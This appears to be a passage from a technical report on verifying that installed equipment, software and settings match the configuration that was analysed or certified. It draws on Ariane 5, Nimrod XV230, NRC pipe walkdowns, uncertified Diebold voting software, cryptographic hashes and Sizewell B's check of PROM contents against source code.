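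Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but they protected only four, to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its maximum workload. The horizontal bias was one of the three they left unprotected, because they reasoned that those values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

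An outside reviewer would have struggled to see the problem. The source code contained no direct reference to the reasons for leaving the variables unprotected, and the Board described the assumption as "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". Inspecting the rocket wouldn't have helped, because the installed unit was the one specified.

The supplier could have exposed the fault by feeding the unit simulated signals for Ariane 5's predicted flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. It was not told to do this, because the specification omitted the trajectory. Engineers at another facility simulated complete Ariane 5 flights many times, but used software models in place of the real inertial units. The project had planned to connect the real units but dropped the idea in 1992. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for this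 decision, but saw a definite risk in assuming that the unit's own qualification tests or its use on Ariane 4 had validated it. A reviewer who read the simulation results would have seen successful flights on the new trajectory, without learning that the real inertial units, which could not handle that trajectory, had been left out.

The wrong assumption about velocity destroyed the rocket only in combination with the decision to shut down the processor, which the Board considered fatal. The Board traced that decision to the programme's habit of planning only for random hardware faults. A backup is a sensible protection against those, but it is useless against a design error that both units share. The Board also said the review process contributed to the failure, because reviewers had not fully analysed the software's limits or noticed that the tests were inadequate to reveal them.

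ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists the remedies, including switching off the alignment routine at lift-off and running complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible. The Board also wanted every mission-critical device to have its operating limits stated. A reviewer could then have compared the inertial unit's limits with the new trajectory, much as the hoist's stated maximum load can be compared with what it has to lift.

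MCAS had a similar history. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's engineers didn't think of it as new, partly because a version was already flying on a military tanker. But the House Committee pointed out that the tanker used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, its MCAS moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and its pilots could cancel the movement by pulling back on the stick. The tanker's good record therefore reflected those protections too. An analysis can fail to match the same installed system in more than one way.

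### A reviewer who accepts the supplier's description

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry (the Nimrod Review, published in 2009), attributed the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017).

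The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that it was safe enough to use, which was prepared between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, which had inherited the aircraft from its manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave calls the safety case a "lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. He assigns substantial responsibility to BAE Systems and a share to QinetiQ.

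The Review, as quoted by Bruxelles2 (2009), traced this to a widespread assumption among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and found that this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. But the aircraft had changed during those years. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the Review's summary, lists an additional air-conditioning system from about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment from about 1989. Flights before 1989 are weak evidence about an aircraft with that refuelling equipment. A duct in the added air-conditioning system also burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, which was a warning while the safety case was still being prepared.

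The Ministry and QinetiQ were the obvious bodies to challenge BAE's work. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the Ministry accepted it with little review, and Haddon-Cave found that neither body had asked "some intelligent questions". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

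The Review considered the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident, so better questioning might have saved the aircraft. But most of its criticism is about errors and missed hazards that would have been serious even if BAE had described every pipe correctly. Nimrod is mainly an example of how a wrong belief about a system can survive a review. An independent adviser who accepts the supplier's account adds no new evidence that it is correct.

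### Which check would find which mismatch

| How the mismatch arises | Reading documents | Inspecting or testing the equipment | Asking how people use the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design changes after its assessment (737 MAX) | Finds it, if the reader compares revisions | Finds it only if someone compares the result with the assessment | Can reveal the new low-speed role |
| The equipment departs from its drawings (Deepwater Horizon) | Misses it | Finds it, by tracing or operating the circuits | Usually misses it |
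| A component keeps its old analysis (Ariane 5) | Likely to miss it, because the new conditions are absent | Inspection misses it; a test under the new conditions finds it | Finds it |
| The reviewer accepts the supplier's description (Nimrod) | Finds it only if the reviewer asks for the underlying evidence | Could find an exposed hot pipe | Can reveal changes that undermine the service record |

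The 737 MAX mismatch was the easiest to detect. A reviewer only had to compare the revision letter from the safety assessment with the one from the software awaiting certification, which required no understanding of aerodynamics. Deciding whether the difference mattered would have taken much more work and meant questioning Boeing's judgement that high speed was the critical case.

Checking documents reveals a change only if somebody recorded it. On Deepwater Horizon, a reviewer with a perfect set of diagrams would still have needed a technician to test the wiring. But an inspection can confirm that the specified part is in place without revealing that the part is unsuitable there. This would have happened with Ariane 5's inertial unit.

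For Ariane 5, it would have helped to know how fast the rocket would be moving sideways while the alignment routine was still running. The trajectory specialists could have told the unit's supplier, but the unit's specification gave the supplier no reason to ask.

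## Comparing a plant with the documents behind its analysis

In July 1979 the NRC asked every owner of a U.S. power reactor, finished or under construction, to verify that the earthquake analysis of its safety-related pipes applied to the pipes installed in the plant. PG&E completed this check for Unit 1 of Diablo Canyon without finding the mirror-image error, but the check is still a useful model because the NRC specified which documents to list, what to measure and what to do about a difference.

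The NRC's *Bulletin 79-14* (1979) describes two problems in earthquake analyses. Some analysts had added up loads with their plus and minus signs, so that the loads partly cancelled on paper. Others had used inputs that didn't match the plant. At Surry 1 in Virginia, which had both problems, inspectors found supports of the wrong type or in the wrong place, and pipes routed differently from the drawings. These differences, which a check of the arithmetic alone would have missed, accounted for most of the overstressed pipe at Surry.

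### The steps

The owner first had 30 days to list the design documents that had supplied inputs to the earthquake analysis of each safety-related system. Each entry needed the document's title, identification number, revision and date, and a description of the inputs it supplied. These documents form a baseline for the analysis and may differ from the drawings that staff use now.

The owner then chose the attributes to inspect. The NRC wanted these to include the geometry of each pipe run, the design, position, function and clearance of its supports, the fittings set into concrete, the attachments to the pipe, and the positions and weights of valves and the devices that operate them. All of these affect how a pipe shakes or how much shaking its supports can take. The request covered safety-related pipes at least 2½ inches in diameter, and smaller ones in the top earthquake category whose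 motion had been analysed by computer.

Inspectors went first to the areas that people can enter while the reactor is running. There they had to check every system without a backup, and one system from each set of duplicates, and report within 60 days. They had 120 days for everything else, including areas accessible only during a shutdown. If the early results cast doubt on whether a system would work, the owner had to speed up the remaining inspections.

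The NRC issued two supplements within ten weeks, evidently because owners had questions about how thorough to be. In August it told them to measure accurately enough to show that each item was within its tolerance, and to remove insulation or provide access where they couldn't see something important. They could rely on quality assurance records for valve weights and materials, which nobody can check by looking. In September the NRC discouraged estimating lengths by eye, and required anyone who did so to label the figure as an estimate. Where insulation hid the details of supports, inspectors had to uncover at least 10% of those supports in each round and schedule the others for later. They didn't have to take anything apart to measure a clearance.

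The labelling rule matters because an estimate on a drawing soon becomes indistinguishable from a measurement. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) gives similar advice for its own sites. *Walkdowns*, part of the 1993 edition of its configuration management standard, recommends identifying any unverified information on a marked-up document, since it is likely to mislead the next person who uses the document.

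For each discrepancy, an engineer had two days to judge whether the system would still work in the most severe earthquake for which the plant must be able to shut down safely. A calculation had to follow within 30 days. If either raised doubts, the plant's licence conditions determined what happened next. The owner also had to either check whether the analysis was still valid and redo it where necessary, or change the plant to match the documents. Finally, the owner had to correct the drawings and explain how it would include later changes to the pipes in both the drawings and the earthquake analysis.

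### What a missing support does to a pipe

The position of a support matters more than it might seem to. A straight pipe resting on a support at each end has a natural frequency of

$$f = \frac{\pi}{2L^2}\sqrt{\frac{EI}{m}}$$

where $L$ is the distance between supports, $m$ is the mass of each unit of length, $E$ is the stiffness of the steel and $I$ depends on the shape of the pipe's cross-section. If a support is missing, only $L$ changes, but the frequency varies as $1/L^2$.

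Take a pipe that crosses three supports 10 feet apart and has a natural frequency of 40 hertz. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Suppose that the floor's response spectrum levels off above 33 hertz. The pipe is then effectively rigid: it moves with the floor and feels only the floor's own peak acceleration, say 0.5 g. Now suppose that nobody installed the middle support. The span doubles to 20 feet and the frequency falls to

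$$40 \times \left(\frac{10}{20}\right)^2 = 10 \text{ hertz}$$

which is in the range where the building amplifies the earthquake. If the floor's spectrum is 2 g at 10 hertz, the pipe accelerates four times as hard as the analyst calculated. Bending stress is proportional to the acceleration times $L^2$, so it increases by a factor of

$$\frac{2}{0.5} \times \left(\frac{20}{10}\right)^2 = 16.$$

The missing support matters mainly in an earthquake. Without it, the stress from the pipe's own weight only quadruples, which the pipe may bear easily, so the plant could run for years without any sign of trouble.

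Even a support only about a foot out of place uses up the margin, because a span of just over 11 feet lowers the same pipe's frequency to 33 hertz. An extra support makes the pipe stiffer, but it also adds stress if it holds a hot pipe where the designer left it free to expand.

### Which revision the inspector carries

The NRC's second supplement addresses which revision of a drawing the inspector should take into the plant. The inspector can use the revision that the analyst used, but some engineering firms were recommending the latest one. The inspector would mark any differences between that drawing and the plant, then send it back to the firm, where the analyst would compare it with the inputs to the analysis. The NRC accepted both methods, but pointed out that under the second, the analyst rather than the inspector identifies the discrepancies.

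In an invented example, an analyst in 1974 uses revision 2 of a drawing, which puts a support 10 feet from a wall. Two years later a crew moves the support to 13 feet to make room for a duct, and a draughtsman correctly issues revision 3. In 1979 an inspector with revision 3 measures 13 feet and confirms the dimension. The plant matches its current drawing, so the inspector marks no corrections, but the earthquake analysis still has the support at 10 feet. An analyst who looks only for the inspector's corrections will miss this. To find it, the analyst would have to compare the whole drawing, including the parts the inspector confirmed, with the analysis's original inputs.

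An inspector with revision 2 would find the moved support immediately, but that method has a weakness of its own, as the table shows.

| Analysis (revision 2) | Latest drawing (revision 3) | Plant | Inspector with revision 2 | Inspector with revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ft | 13 ft | 13 ft | Finds the discrepancy | Sees no difference; the analyst has to find it |
| 10 ft | 13 ft | 10 ft | Sees no difference, and the wrong drawing stays in use | Marks the drawing; the analyst finds that the analysis is still right |
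| 10 ft | 10 ft | 13 ft | Finds the discrepancy | Marks the drawing; the analyst finds the discrepancy |

In the middle row, the crew never moved the support, so the existing analysis is valid but the current drawing is wrong. The next analysis may well be wrong if it uses that drawing.

Neither method works if nobody knows which revision of a drawing the inspector used. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-66* (1985) describes inspection reports that often didn't show this at Nine Mile Point 2, then under construction in New York. More than 30% of the design changes there resulted from errors or gaps in earlier changes, and staff had bypassed the rule requiring them to update the drawings. At Braidwood in Illinois, some design changes were based on superseded drawings. Workers then installed a pipe support using a version other than the latest approved design, and inspectors checked it against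 the same wrong version.

### One plant's inspection and what followed

Davis-Besse, a one-reactor plant in Ohio, was already on the NRC's list of plants with significant differences, because stiffening plates were missing from the supports of its main steam line. The plant's owner sent inspectors through the accessible areas between 30 July and 21 September 1979. Toledo Edison (1979) reported that they had checked 27,000 feet of pipe and about 3,000 supports.

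The company divided the pipes into 68 inspection packages. Each contained the current revision of the piping drawing, drawings of the valves and supports, and checklists. A two-person team was responsible for each package. The teams averaged 14 years in the nuclear industry, and they had classroom and field training and a written procedure with tolerances. A stress analyst was on site for the first three weeks to answer questions. The teams inspected both members of each duplicate pair, although the NRC would have accepted one at this stage.

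The teams carried current drawings, so the comparison with the analysis came later, at the offices of the engineering company Bechtel. A stress analyst there reviewed the marked-up drawings and the list of discrepancies, and checked whether the valve weights in the analysis matched the suppliers' figures. Bechtel also audited the fieldwork. The NRC audited the inspection procedure, so outside scrutiny at this stage covered the method more than the pipes.

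The discrepancies found in the first half of the packages filled 24 sheets. Many were welds that differed from the drawing. Some supports were more than three feet from their expected position. One calculation for the make-up water system, which replaces water lost from other systems, was affected by thirteen extra supports, and another by a support that nobody had installed. The engineers sorted the necessary work into three grades:

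- If a minor discrepancy affected only a support, they recalculated that support.
- If a support was out of place by more than the tolerance, they did a hand calculation for the pipe and the neighbouring supports.
- If a support was missing, or the analysis had used a preliminary valve weight or the wrong response spectrum, they repeated the whole stress calculation.

The spectra are notable because PG&E's inspectors didn't have to check this kind of input. Several entries concern pipes or supports that extended across two areas of the Davis-Besse buildings. The reviewers noted that the analysis of these should have used an envelope, a curve that takes the higher of the two areas' values at each frequency. They also noted that the analysis of part of the steam generator drains should have used the curves for another area. Such a review might still have missed the error at Diablo Canyon, because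 a reviewer who looks up the right place on a mislabelled diagram gets the wrong curve.

On 1 October, with the detailed reviews half finished, Toledo Edison reported that, on a preliminary evaluation, no discrepancy would stop a system from working. On 19 October Toledo Edison (1979) reported that the reviews were complete and had led to the same conclusion. The company cited this result as grounds for leaving the inaccessible pipes until a shutdown planned for March 1980.

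Those pipes did less well. Toledo Edison (1980) reported in June that the second inspection had found two deviations that affected whether a system would work, and that it would correct both before restarting the reactor. The later engineering review caught these deviations after the two-day reviews had passed them. In a follow-up letter, Toledo Edison (1981) said it fixed them before settling how serious they were, because that would have taken more analysis than the 30-day evaluation allowed and the reactor was already shut down. It also concluded that no deficiency would have adversely affected the operation of any safety system, which is hard to reconcile with its 1980 report.

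The engineers also underestimated how much of the analysis they would have to redo. They had expected to repeat 44 of the 139 stress calculations for the inaccessible pipes by computer, but repeated 76, and another 33 needed a hand calculation. They did not have to reroute any pipes. Of about 1,500 supports, the engineers reanalysed about 300 and found that about 45 needed physical changes. Slightly more than half of these changes were moderate, such as adding a brace. All but one of the others were minor, such as resetting a spring.

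Even for the accessible pipes, the plant still needed changes after the finding of "no effect on operability". In December 1980 Toledo Edison still had 207 modifications to make outside the containment under Bulletin 79-14, most of them more complex than it had expected. A pipe support can work today without having the margin that its design requires. NRC criteria allowed a plant to keep running if a support's safety factor was below its design value but at least two, as long as the owner restored the full margin promptly, or by the next refuelling if the support was hard to reach. Under a similar rule, the workshop hoist with a factor of 3.6 could stay in use for a while even though it should have a factor of five.

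Toledo Edison (1984) reported that it had finished the physical work in February 1984, about four and a half years after the first inspection. The NRC later cited the company for leaving some supports in a "short-term operable" state for three to five years. It also found no approved procedure for exchanging design information between Bechtel, which analysed the pipes, and ITT Grinnell, which reanalysed many of the supports. Toledo Edison (1986) accepted that it had not fully complied, but argued that this did no harm, because the companies had documented their exchanges by letter and ITT Grinnell's work had gone through Bechtel's design controls. The same sort of hand-over had let the mislabelled sketch through at Diablo Canyon.

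### Plants that had to shut down or rebuild

The NRC attached a list of plants to its request. These are some of the differences that had prompted it:

| Plant | Difference from the original design | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| FitzPatrick | Similar to those at Surry | The owner reanalysed the pipes as built |
| Pilgrim | Snubbers (devices that hold a pipe against sudden movement) of the wrong size, and faulty welds | The plant shut down to restore the original design |
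| Brunswick 1 and 2 | Undersized supports | Both units shut down to restore the original design |
| St. Lucie | Missing supports, and supports on the wrong pipes | The owner had to install the right supports before restarting |
| Nine Mile Point | Missing supports | The owner installed them before restarting |

These are plants where someone had already found problems, so the list doesn't show how common such problems were. Later evidence suggests they were not rare. By 1985, according to the NRC, owners had responded to Bulletin 79-14 with extensive reanalysis or modification of pipes at many plants. The work also took far longer than 120 days. Georgia Power sent the NRC its summary report on Unit 2 of the Hatch plant in July 1988, nine years after the original request.

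Toledo Edison's conclusion about its accessible pipes was therefore a relatively good result, yet the company went on to change more than 200 supports at the plant. Anyone who reads only the first letter from such an inspection will probably get too favourable an impression, because the early results come from a quick evaluation of the most accessible pipes.

### What a walkdown cannot see

Inspectors can't see every part of a plant. At Davis-Besse, insulation covered 779 of the items due for inspection in the first round. Workers uncovered 690 of them but couldn't remove the insulation from the main steam pipes while they were hot. Another 600 feet of pipe in the accessible areas was out of reach, and the inspectors stayed out of areas with high radiation.

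Other properties can't be seen even up close. An inspector can see that a valve is in the right place and read its nameplate, but can't weigh it or see what grade of steel a support is made of. Many of the Davis-Besse entries concern valves whose weight in the analysis differed from the supplier's figure, and finding these differences required comparing documents.

The inspector depends on records for these properties, and records can be false. In 1983 workers at Rancho Seco in California added a vent line to the reactor's cooling system. The job included bracing a nearby nitrogen pipe and altering its supports. According to the NRC, records showed this work as completed and inspected, but nobody had done it. Four feet of one-inch pipe had no support, and a weld on the vent line failed from fatigue. Reactor coolant leaked at 20 gallons per minute, and operators had no valve to isolate the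 leak. Anyone who compared the pipe with the drawing could have seen that the braces were missing.

A walkdown also can't find a mistake in the design. According to Toledo Edison's *Supplemental Information for LER NP-32-79-13*, ITT Grinnell's staff found such mistakes in November 1979 while doing calculations for a related NRC request about the base plates of supports. The design of eleven earthquake supports at Davis-Besse was less conservative than ITT Grinnell's own criteria required, yet all eleven could have matched their drawings exactly. A later supplement from Toledo Edison described the errors as random, with no general fault in the design method. Random errors are harder to find because an engineer who catches one still doesn't know where to look for the others.

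An inspection describes the plant on one day. It can't show how a valve will be set next month, or whether the crew uses a pump the way the analyst expected. An inspector also can't tell from the outside of a cabinet which software version is running inside.

### Vertical slices and configuration audits

A walkdown like the one at Davis-Besse covers thousands of items, with the same few questions for each. In a vertical-slice review, the reviewers instead examine one system in depth, such as the pumps that feed water to the steam generators in an emergency. They follow it from the safety requirement through the calculations, drawings and purchase orders to the installed equipment, its test results and the operators' instructions. At each step they check whether the information used matches what the previous step produced.

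A vertical slice can reveal faults in the hand-overs between organisations, which are hard for either organisation to see alone. The Department of Energy considers vertical slices mainly diagnostic. They show whether a problem exists, but they generally don't resolve discrepancies or produce corrected drawings, so a site that finds a problem still needs walkdowns to establish its extent. A good result is evidence about the chosen system and the people who worked on it, but much weaker evidence about a system that another contractor designed.

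Even a slice can miss an error if the reviewers don't ask the right question at the right step, as happened in the NRC's audit of Diablo Canyon's earthquake analysis.

Engineers who buy or build complex equipment often use two kinds of configuration audit. In a physical configuration audit, they compare the finished item with the drawings, parts lists and software versions that are supposed to define it. In a functional configuration audit, they compare its test results with its performance requirements. An auditor doing a physical audit of the workshop hoist would find the 8-millimetre cable. An auditor doing a functional audit would review the load tests. If the only test on file used a one-tonne weight, the hoist would appear to lift its load without trouble, and the auditor would have to notice that nobody had tested for a safety factor of five.

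Fermi 2 in Michigan shows why the physical comparison is necessary even when test results are good. In 1984 NRC inspectors found several discrepancies in its electrical and instrument installations that construction checks and pre-operational testing had missed. The owner then reinspected nearly all of these installations and found over 7,300 discrepancies. If left uncorrected, 154 of them, including wiring errors and wrong components, could have disabled a safety-related component or system or made it malfunction. Another 300 were faulty installations that could have impaired safe operation. About 1,900 were errors in the drawings of correctly installed hardware. The remaining 5,000 or so were minor, such as incorrect wire tags.

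An item can also pass both audits and still be wrong for its job, like Ariane 5's inertial unit, whose specification was incomplete. Both audits take the requirements as given, so someone else has to check the requirements against how people will use the equipment.

### Risk models of the plant as built and as operated

The analysed configuration of a nuclear plant includes assumptions about people as well as drawings of equipment. These assumptions are particularly important in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines the chances of equipment failures and human errors to estimate how often an accident such as damage to the reactor core might happen. Risk analysts say that a PRA should represent the plant "as built and as operated". A model with every pump in the right place can still be wrong if it assumes that the crew will start the spare pump in ten minutes when they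 need thirty.

In the United States, the main requirements for PRAs come from a joint standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (ASME/ANS). The NRC endorses the 2009 edition, with exceptions and clarifications, in Revision 3 of its Regulatory Guide 1.200, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020). The guide uses four measures of whether a PRA is acceptable: how well it represents the plant, its scope, its level of detail, and whether it conforms to the NRC's position on technical content and peer review. The standard also covers peer review, and it requires the model itself to be kept under configuration control.

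Analysts usually check whether the documents match the plant by combining walkdowns with interviews of operators and system engineers. Suppose a model relies on the crew opening a valve by hand within ten minutes of an alarm. The drawing shows the valve, the emergency procedure includes opening it, and an inspector finds it where it should be. An operator might then explain that the valve is three metres up, that the ladder is in a locked store at night, and that opening the valve took twenty-five minutes in the last drill, none of which is in the drawing.

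Interviews have weaknesses too. People may describe the official procedure because they think the interviewer wants to hear it, or they may remember the drill that went well. It makes sense to ask more than one crew, and to time the action where possible.

The NRC relies heavily on the peer reviewers. According to its guide, if an owner follows the guide, NRC staff don't need to review the basic model in depth and can concentrate on the key assumptions and the concerns the peer reviewers raised. This divides the work efficiently, but if the peer reviewers accept a description of the plant without testing it, NRC staff may have no particular reason to check it themselves.

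When a reactor exists only as a design, nobody can do a walkdown or ask an operator what happens in practice. The NRC acknowledges that the standard was written for operating reactors and that analysts at the design stage can't meet some of its requirements as written. A PRA from that stage describes the intended plant, so someone has to compare it with the real plant later.

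## Confirming installed software and settings

An inspector on a walkdown can't tell by looking at a controller which program it is running. The label on the circuit board shows only which program somebody meant to load. A version number on a screen is slightly better evidence, but if a programmer changes the code and forgets to change the number, two different programs will have the same version number.

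Small differences also matter more in software than in steel parts. An 11-millimetre cable is nearly as strong as a 12-millimetre one, so the workshop hoist passes with either. But changing one character in the hoist's controller software, from "greater than" to "less than", could make it block light loads and lift heavy ones. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) describes this lack of continuity as the main difference between computer systems and conventional equipment. It limits what anyone can conclude from successful tests and makes the effect of a change much harder to predict. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a finding about version 2.1 is nearly true of version 2.2.

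### From source code to the running program

Reviewers usually read source code, the text that programmers write. Most mathematical proofs about programs also concern source code. But Myreen (2009) points out in *Automatic reverse engineering for formal verification* that source code "is not what runs on real hardware". A processor runs machine code, a long series of numbers. Several steps separate source code from machine code, and each can introduce a discrepancy.

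| Step | What happens | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Someone takes the approved source code from an archive | They take an earlier or later version |
| Compiling | A program called a compiler translates the source into machine code | The compiler has a defect, or someone runs it with different options |
| Linking | Another tool joins the pieces and adds ready-made library code | It adds a library version that nobody reviewed |
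| Loading | A technician copies the finished file, the binary, into the device | The technician copies the wrong file or updates only some of the devices |
| Running | The processor executes what is in its memory | The old program keeps running until someone restarts the device |
| Setting | Engineers enter limits, ranges and options for the site | A limit is wrong, or a safety function is off |

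### Uncertified voting software in California

In 2003, California counties could use only voting systems that the state had certified. A state review of an upgrade to Diebold's touchscreen machines revealed that two county registrars had already installed it without approval (Hoffman and Reiterman, 2003, *Secretary of State Orders Audit of All Counties' Voting Systems*). At least one county had used unapproved software in the election of 7 October. Kevin Shelley, the Secretary of State, ordered an audit of the voting systems in all 58 counties. The state made Diebold pay for the audit of its machines before certifying a new model (Zetter, 2003, *E-Vote Firm's Bill Comes Due*).

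The auditors presented their first results to a state panel in December. The Interesting People mailing list's *Report on the use of uncertified software in California voting machines* (2003), written by someone who attended, says that all 17 counties with Diebold equipment were using some uncertified version of the software. Evil Genius Chronicles' *Diebold Monkeyshines in California* (2003) repeats a press report that three counties had used software without federal qualification, a separate approval. Both counts are second-hand, but they don't conflict because they measure different things.

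With an uncertified version installed, the certification tests were no longer evidence about the machines that people voted on, and a state official worried that this could cast doubt on close races in the three counties. The machines didn't necessarily miscount any votes, and the new version might even have been better. On 30 April 2004, according to the Santa Clara County Grand Jury, Shelley banned Diebold's touchscreens in four counties. He also asked for a criminal and civil investigation of the company. The Los Angeles Times' *State Blocks Digital Voting* reported that Diebold had apologised for using unapproved software in Alameda County but disputed Shelley's accusations.

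### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces a number 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file changes about half of the bits in the result. The chance that two different files have the same hash by accident is about

$$2^{-256} \approx 10^{-77}$$

which is negligible. Nobody has published a practical way to construct two such files on purpose for SHA-256, although researchers have done it for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1.

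For the hoist, the reviewer would compute the hash of the version 2.1 binary during the review and record it in the baseline. After installation, a technician would read the controller's memory and compute the hash again. If the hashes match, the two binaries are identical, and confirming this doesn't require understanding the program. A check like this could have exposed the uncertified software in California if the auditors had hashes of the certified versions and a way to read the machines' memory.

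The reviewer should compute the reference hash from the copy they examined. If the supplier sends both the program and its hash, a match shows only that the copy arrived intact. The reading from the device also has to be trustworthy. If the controller computes its own hash, a tampered program can simply return the expected number. The technician can avoid this by reading the memory chip with separate equipment. (For AI models on remote computers, where this isn't possible, secure hardware can sign a statement about what it is running.)

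Even a trustworthy hash match may not cover the settings, which are often stored in a separate part of the memory because they legitimately differ between sites. It also doesn't cover the sensors and wiring, or show that the binary was built from the source code that the reviewer read.

A hash mismatch is also hard to interpret. Rebuilding the same program with a new date stamp changes the hash completely, as does removing the overload check, so someone still has to find out what changed.

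### Reproducible builds

A reviewer can check whether a binary came from a given source by compiling the source again and comparing the hashes of the two binaries. The hashes often differ even when the source is the same and nobody has tampered with either build, because compilers and packaging tools may put the build time or the name of the programmer's folder into the binary, or process files in whatever order the computer lists them.

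A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same binary. To achieve this, developers set the recorded date to a fixed value, sort the files, remove folder names and specify the exact versions of the compiler and libraries. An outside reviewer can then build the program and compare its hash with that of the installed copy. If the hashes match, the reviewer no longer has to trust the supplier's claim about which source produced the installed copy.

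Rebuilding the software and comparing it with the installed binary works only if the reviewer can get the source code and build tools, which a supplier may want to keep confidential. It also can't reveal a defect in the compiler. If the compiler translates a subtraction as an addition, it will do so for the reviewer too, and the two faulty binaries will match. The comparison misses the error because both binaries share it, just as the two engineers shared the assumption of a 12-millimetre cable.

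### Comparing source code with memory at Sizewell B

The owner of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that first supplied the grid in 1995, checked the compiler's output directly. The station's primary protection system uses computers to shut down the reactor when instruments show unsafe conditions. Ulbrich's university lecture slides, *Verlässliche Systemsoftware* (2024), describe four redundant channels that vote on whether to shut down. A compiler defect could affect all four at once, as a design error affected both inertial units on Ariane 5. A second, analogue protection system provided a backup.

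The owner, Nuclear Electric, had contractors check the software that Westinghouse had developed. They reviewed the documents, ran about 55,000 randomly generated tests, and used MALPAS, a set of analysis tools from a British defence research laboratory, to compare the source code with its specification. The comparison produced about 2,000 comments. None concerned a possible malfunction, and about 8% led to non-critical changes in the source code. Ulbrich puts the whole effort at 250 person-years, about as much as Westinghouse had already spent.

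The MALPAS analysis covered the source code, but the reactor would depend on machine code in PROMs, chips that hold a program permanently. In *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents*, Pavey and Winsborrow (1993) recognized that the tools that translate source code into binary could introduce errors, and outlined a highly automated way to compare the two.

Nobody can recover the original source from machine code, because the compiler discards names and structure. Nuclear Electric therefore translated both versions into a third language, the one that MALPAS analyses. Ulbrich describes the steps:

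1. Divide the PROM contents into the modules that the compiler originally produced, and convert the numbers into named processor instructions.
2. Use a table generated from the source to work out which variable each memory address holds.
3. Translate the source and the processor instructions into the MALPAS language.
4. Match groups of instructions to source statements, using loops, branches and calls to other procedures as landmarks. Where the match is unclear, an engineer decides.
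5. Derive what each source statement does to the variables, and have MALPAS check that the matching instructions do the same.

Suppose the source sets a margin equal to the limit minus the load. The machine code might fetch the load, reverse its sign and add the limit. This looks different from the source but has the same effect, so it passes the check. If the machine code computed the load minus the limit, it would fail.

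The comparison found 11 discrepancies, one of which was a serious compiler defect. Ulbrich takes these figures from a 2001 doctoral thesis by Buttle and notes that the results were leaked, never officially published. They are therefore weaker evidence than a published report, and they do not show whether the defect could have prevented a shutdown. If the results are correct, though, an exceptionally thorough analysis of the source code had missed the defect, and rebuilding the program with the same compiler would have reproduced it.

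The method treated 8-, 16- and 32-bit whole numbers as the same type, and engineers had to restore the distinction by hand where it mattered. An unsigned 16-bit variable cannot hold a number above 65,535, so adding 40,000 to 40,000 gives 14,464. A comparison that ignores the size of the variable could miss that kind of error, which is similar to the error that destroyed Ariane 5. The source-code translator was also a modified version of the one used in the earlier MALPAS analysis, so the same mistake could have affected both checks.

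Sizewell B's programming language, PL/M, is simple, which made the comparison easier. Ulbrich warns that more complex languages could make it harder, and that some of the ways modern compilers rearrange programs to speed them up could make it impossible. An alternative is to prove once that the compiler always translates correctly. Kanabar (2023), in *Verified compilation of a purely functional language to a realistic machine semantics*, explains that conclusions about the source code then also apply to the machine code, but counts only two general-purpose compilers with such an end-to-end proof. Even with this proof, the user must still trust a small set of other components.

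None of this shows that the source code is right. The Independent reported on a letter in which a professional society's safety-critical software group found gaps in the evidence that the Sizewell B program met its specification. The group also considered it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program. A perfect match between the source code and the PROM would not have resolved either objection.

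Britain still uses several of these checks. For the UK EPR, the reactor design under construction at Hinkley Point C, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists statistical testing, static analysis and compiler validation among the independent checks of the protection system. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering company Atkins will use MALPAS to verify the protection software, in the largest formal proof yet attempted with that tool.

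### Trip points, bypasses and wiring

A program's settings can be as extensive as its code. The Shape of Code's *Street cred has no place in guidelines for nuclear power stations* (2013) quotes an IAEA report that lists 100,000 lines of source code for Sizewell B's protection system, plus around 100,000 lines of configuration and calibration data for each channel. A reviewer who verifies only the source code can miss incorrect reactor limits in the settings.

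A trip point is the value at which a safety system acts. Suppose that a chemical plant must shut down when the pressure in a vessel reaches 50 bar. A pressure sensor sends the controller a current of 4 milliamps at zero pressure and 20 milliamps at the top of its range. The controller expects a range of 0 to 100 bar, but a technician has fitted a replacement sensor with a range of 0 to 160 bar. At a true pressure of $p$ bar, the current is $4 + 16p/160$ milliamps, which the controller converts to

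$$100 \times \frac{16p/160}{16} = 0.625\,p$$

so it reads 50 bar only when the true pressure is 80. The program's hash matches and the trip point is 50, exactly as the documents require. (The numbers are invented.)

Whether a test finds this fault depends on where the technician starts. If they disconnect the sensor and feed 12 milliamps into the controller, the controller reads 50 bar and trips, so the system passes, even though it does not trip when 50 bar of real pressure is applied to the sensor. A useful test therefore runs from the sensor to the valve or switch that makes the plant safe.

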